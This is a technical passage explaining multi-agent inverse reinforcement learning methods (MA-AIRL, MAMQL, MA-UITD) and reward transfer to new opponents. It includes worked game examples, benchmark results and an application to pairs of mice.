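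In the game with A and B and λ = 1, a player chooses A with probability 0.88 if the other is playing A and 0.27 if the other is playing B. In the long run, both choose A in 61 per cent of rounds, both choose B in 22 per cent, and they mismatch in the remaining 17 per cent. In the quantal response equilibrium at the same level of noise, they mismatch in nearly a third of rounds, because each acts without knowing the other's current choice.

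This definition always gives one answer because it selects a single equilibrium, regardless of which one the agents play. At λ = 4 and with the true payoffs, it predicts that both players choose A in 98 per cent of rounds. If two players have settled on B, their behaviour contradicts the model, even though (B, B) is a Nash equilibrium.

### Why MA-AIRL uses pseudolikelihood

The long-run distribution usually has no convenient formula when the agents' rewards differ. Yu and colleagues replace its likelihood with a pseudolikelihood, a device that the statistician Julian Besag introduced in 1975. For each recorded step, it multiplies the probabilities of each agent's action given what the others actually did:

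maximise Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s), summing over all agents and recorded steps

Each factor is the exponential rule from step 2. Yu and colleagues proved that these equations have a solution that approaches the maximum of the true likelihood as the number of recordings grows.

With λ = 1, a learner would see player 1 choose A in 88 per cent of the rounds in which player 2 chose A. The log-odds of choosing A are then 2, which equals A's true advantage in that case. When player 2 chose B, player 1 would choose A 27 per cent of the time, so the log-odds are −1 and B is better by 1. The learner can recover both preferences from this one equilibrium. If both players always chose B, it could learn only that player 1 prefers B when player 2 chooses B.

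This depends on the players reacting to each other's current actions. If they act independently, as in the quantal response equilibrium, player 1 chooses A 80 per cent of the time whatever player 2 does. The same calculation then gives A an advantage of about 1.4 in both cases, so the learner would not detect that player 1 wants to coordinate.

The training procedure is simpler than the theory. Each agent has a policy, which takes only the state as input, and an AIRL discriminator, which has a reward part g and a shaping part h. In the published algorithm, g takes the state and the agent's own action as input. In each round, the agents play together, and then each one updates its discriminator, followed by its policy. This is close to running one copy of AIRL per agent in a shared environment, so the experiments support the training procedure more directly than the equilibrium concept.

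Yu and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks. In cooperative navigation, three agents must reach three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. The third task is a version of Keep-Away in which the adversary doesn't know the target. The learners received 200 expert episodes of 50 steps each and began with cloned policies. The table gives average returns and the Pearson correlation between inferred and true rewards over whole runs.

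| Task | Expert's return | Multi-agent GAIL's return | MA-AIRL's return | Reward correlation, multi-agent GAIL | Reward correlation, MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −43.2 | −52.8 | −47.5 | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| Communication | −12.7 | −12.8 | −12.7 | 0.612 | 0.848 |
| Keep-Away | −6.80 | −6.98 | −6.79 | 0.445 | 0.694 |

For Keep-Away, the returns are those of the agent seeking the target, playing against an expert adversary, and the correlations are averaged over both roles. The improvement in imitation is small except in navigation, where random policies score −391. The improvement in the rewards is larger. In navigation, multi-agent GAIL's correlation started high and fell as training continued, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. One would expect this fall if the outputs of multi-agent GAIL's discriminators approach 0.5.

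### IQ-Learn with marginalised critics

MA-AIRL still trains policies and rewards against each other, which can be unstable. Haynam and colleagues avoided this by extending IQ-Learn in a method called Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning from Demonstrations (MAMQL). In a game, the value of an agent's action also depends on what the others do, so MAMQL averages IQ-Learn's action values over their policies:

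Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summing over the others' actions

Haynam and colleagues use what they call a marginalised critic, Q̄ᵢ, which is a learned estimate of agent i's action values, averaged over the other agents' actions. Agent i's policy is then proportional to exp(Q̄ᵢ), and IQ-Learn's objective applies to each agent. As in a quantal response equilibrium, agents respond to these averages and don't need to see each other's current actions.

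MAMQL's averaging requires a finite set of actions. MAMQL learns its explicit reward function in a separate step and, in its published form, collects additional runs of the learned policies.

Haynam and colleagues tested it in three simulated environments: the collecting game Gems, the driving simulator Highway-Env, and Overcooked, in which cooks share a kitchen. They report that it often beat earlier multi-agent methods by a factor of two to five or more in average reward, sample efficiency and reward recovery. All the experts were simulated, so the researchers could compare the inferred rewards with the true ones.

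### Learning from recordings and beliefs

Researchers who study animals usually have a fixed set of recordings and no simulator to train policies in. *MA-UITD*, from October 2026, addresses this case by extending inverse temporal-difference learning, a single-agent method from 2021. MA-UITD learns features Φ of the state s′ that an agent reaches and gives each agent its own weights wᵢ, so that agent i's reward is wᵢ·Φ(s′).

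It also learns the discounted total of each feature that agent i can expect after taking an action. These totals, Ψ̄ᵢ, are like Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, except that they start from a particular state and action and average over the agent's belief about what the others will do. They satisfy

Ψ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = the average of [ Φ(s′) + γ Ψ̄ᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) ]

where s′ is the next state and aᵢ′ the agent's next action. The value of an action is wᵢ·Ψ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ), and better actions are exponentially more likely. Training alternates between making the recorded actions score higher than alternatives and making the equation above hold on recorded transitions. Neither step needs new interaction or a solution to the forward problem.

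The method doesn't assume an equilibrium, because it allows different beliefs about the other agents' policies. If every agent correctly predicts the others' policies, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. If each agent expects the others to reason one level less deeply than it does, the result is a model of limited strategic thinking.

In practice, though, the learner sets each agent's belief equal to the others' recorded behaviour. All the experiments have two agents, and two agents who respond softly to correct beliefs about each other are in a quantal response equilibrium. The experiments therefore don't test whether the method works for agents who misjudge each other.

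### Do the inferred rewards match the true ones?

*MA-UITD* includes the most informative comparison of the recent methods, because all three learned from the same recordings. In Simple Spread, two agents must cover two landmarks. Simple Push is similar to Keep-Away. In Gems, each agent can collect its own gem for a reward of 1, or the two can collect a purple gem together for 6. Each cell shows the average true return, followed by the correlation between inferred and true rewards on individual transitions.

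| Task | Expert | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | −21.6 | −22.1 (0.64) | −28.1 (−0.14) | −21.8 (0.94) |
| Simple Push, adversary | 0.72 | −0.04 (0.18) | 0.47 (0.08) | 0.59 (0.56) |
| Simple Push, other agent | −7.23 | −7.89 (0.58) | −7.44 (0.00) | −7.32 (0.85) |
| Gems | 3.58 | 0.52 (0.23) | 2.59 (0.14) | 2.95 (0.71) |

In Gems, MAMQL's return is five times MA-AIRL's, which agrees with Haynam and colleagues' findings, but in Simple Spread MAMQL does worse than MA-AIRL. In Simple Push, MAMQL imitates both roles better than MA-AIRL, but its rewards are almost uncorrelated with the true ones, so good imitation is weak evidence that a method has found the right reward.

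A low correlation doesn't prove that a reward is wrong either, since potential shaping can change the reward for every transition without changing behaviour. MA-UITD reduces this problem by making rewards depend only on the state reached, which allows less shaping. This also suits games that score agents by their positions.

The experts in Gems cooperated in half of the recordings and competed in the other half. MA-AIRL's agents never collected the purple gem. MAMQL's agents collected it in 51 per cent of cases and MA-UITD's in 45 per cent, but MAMQL's results varied much more between training runs.

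MA-UITD can handle continuous actions, unlike MAMQL, but its results with them were less consistent. The correlation between its learned reward and the true reward was 0.83 in Simple Spread but only 0.34 for the adversary in Simple Push. That adversary's return was −2.29, compared with −0.06 for the expert.

MA-UITD was also applied to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to receive a reward. One mouse in each pair usually led and the other followed. The inferred rewards depended mainly on location for the leaders and more on closeness to the partner for the followers. This result can't be checked against the mice's true rewards, which are unknown. A mouse might also stay close because both animals must be in the zone to be rewarded, rather than because it values closeness itself.

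### New partners and opponents

In all of these comparisons, the other agents have the same preferences as in the recordings. Yu and colleagues tested a learned policy against the kind of expert adversary that had produced the recordings. The same is true of the tests in *MA-UITD*.

Fu and colleagues did consider new opponents. They call a reward player-agnostic if, whatever policies the other agents follow, the best return an agent can get under it is within ε of the best return under the true reward. They use a game of Chicken to show how a reward can fail this test. Two drivers approach a junction. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. In the recordings, driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 always goes straight.

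Under the inferred reward, driver 1 earned 0.5 more by swerving than by going straight, whatever driver 2 did. This reward reproduced the recorded behaviour perfectly. But if a driver who always swerves replaces driver 2, the real driver 1 should go straight and collect 1, while swerving is still the better choice under the inferred reward.

They then simulated an auction in which four bidders compete for one item and the winner pays its own bid. The learner inferred bidder 1's reward from recordings. In the transfer test, the other three bidders valued the item less, so bidder 1 faced weaker competition. The table shows bidder 1's average payoff.

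| Strategy | Original opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Original strategy, kept unchanged | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Inferred reward, neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Inferred reward, one unknown valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Using the neural-network reward worked no better against the new opponents than keeping the old strategy. The last method had the auction's rules built in and had to infer only how much bidder 1 valued the item on average. That was the only unknown, so the recordings were enough to determine the reward, which transferred almost perfectly to the new opponents.

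Such a strong restriction is reasonable in an auction, where the rules determine how payoffs depend on the bids. When the rules don't determine the payoffs, Fu and colleagues suggest watching the same agent, with the same reward, play against different opponents. In Chicken, recordings of driver 1 facing someone who swerves would show that driver 1 sometimes prefers to go straight.
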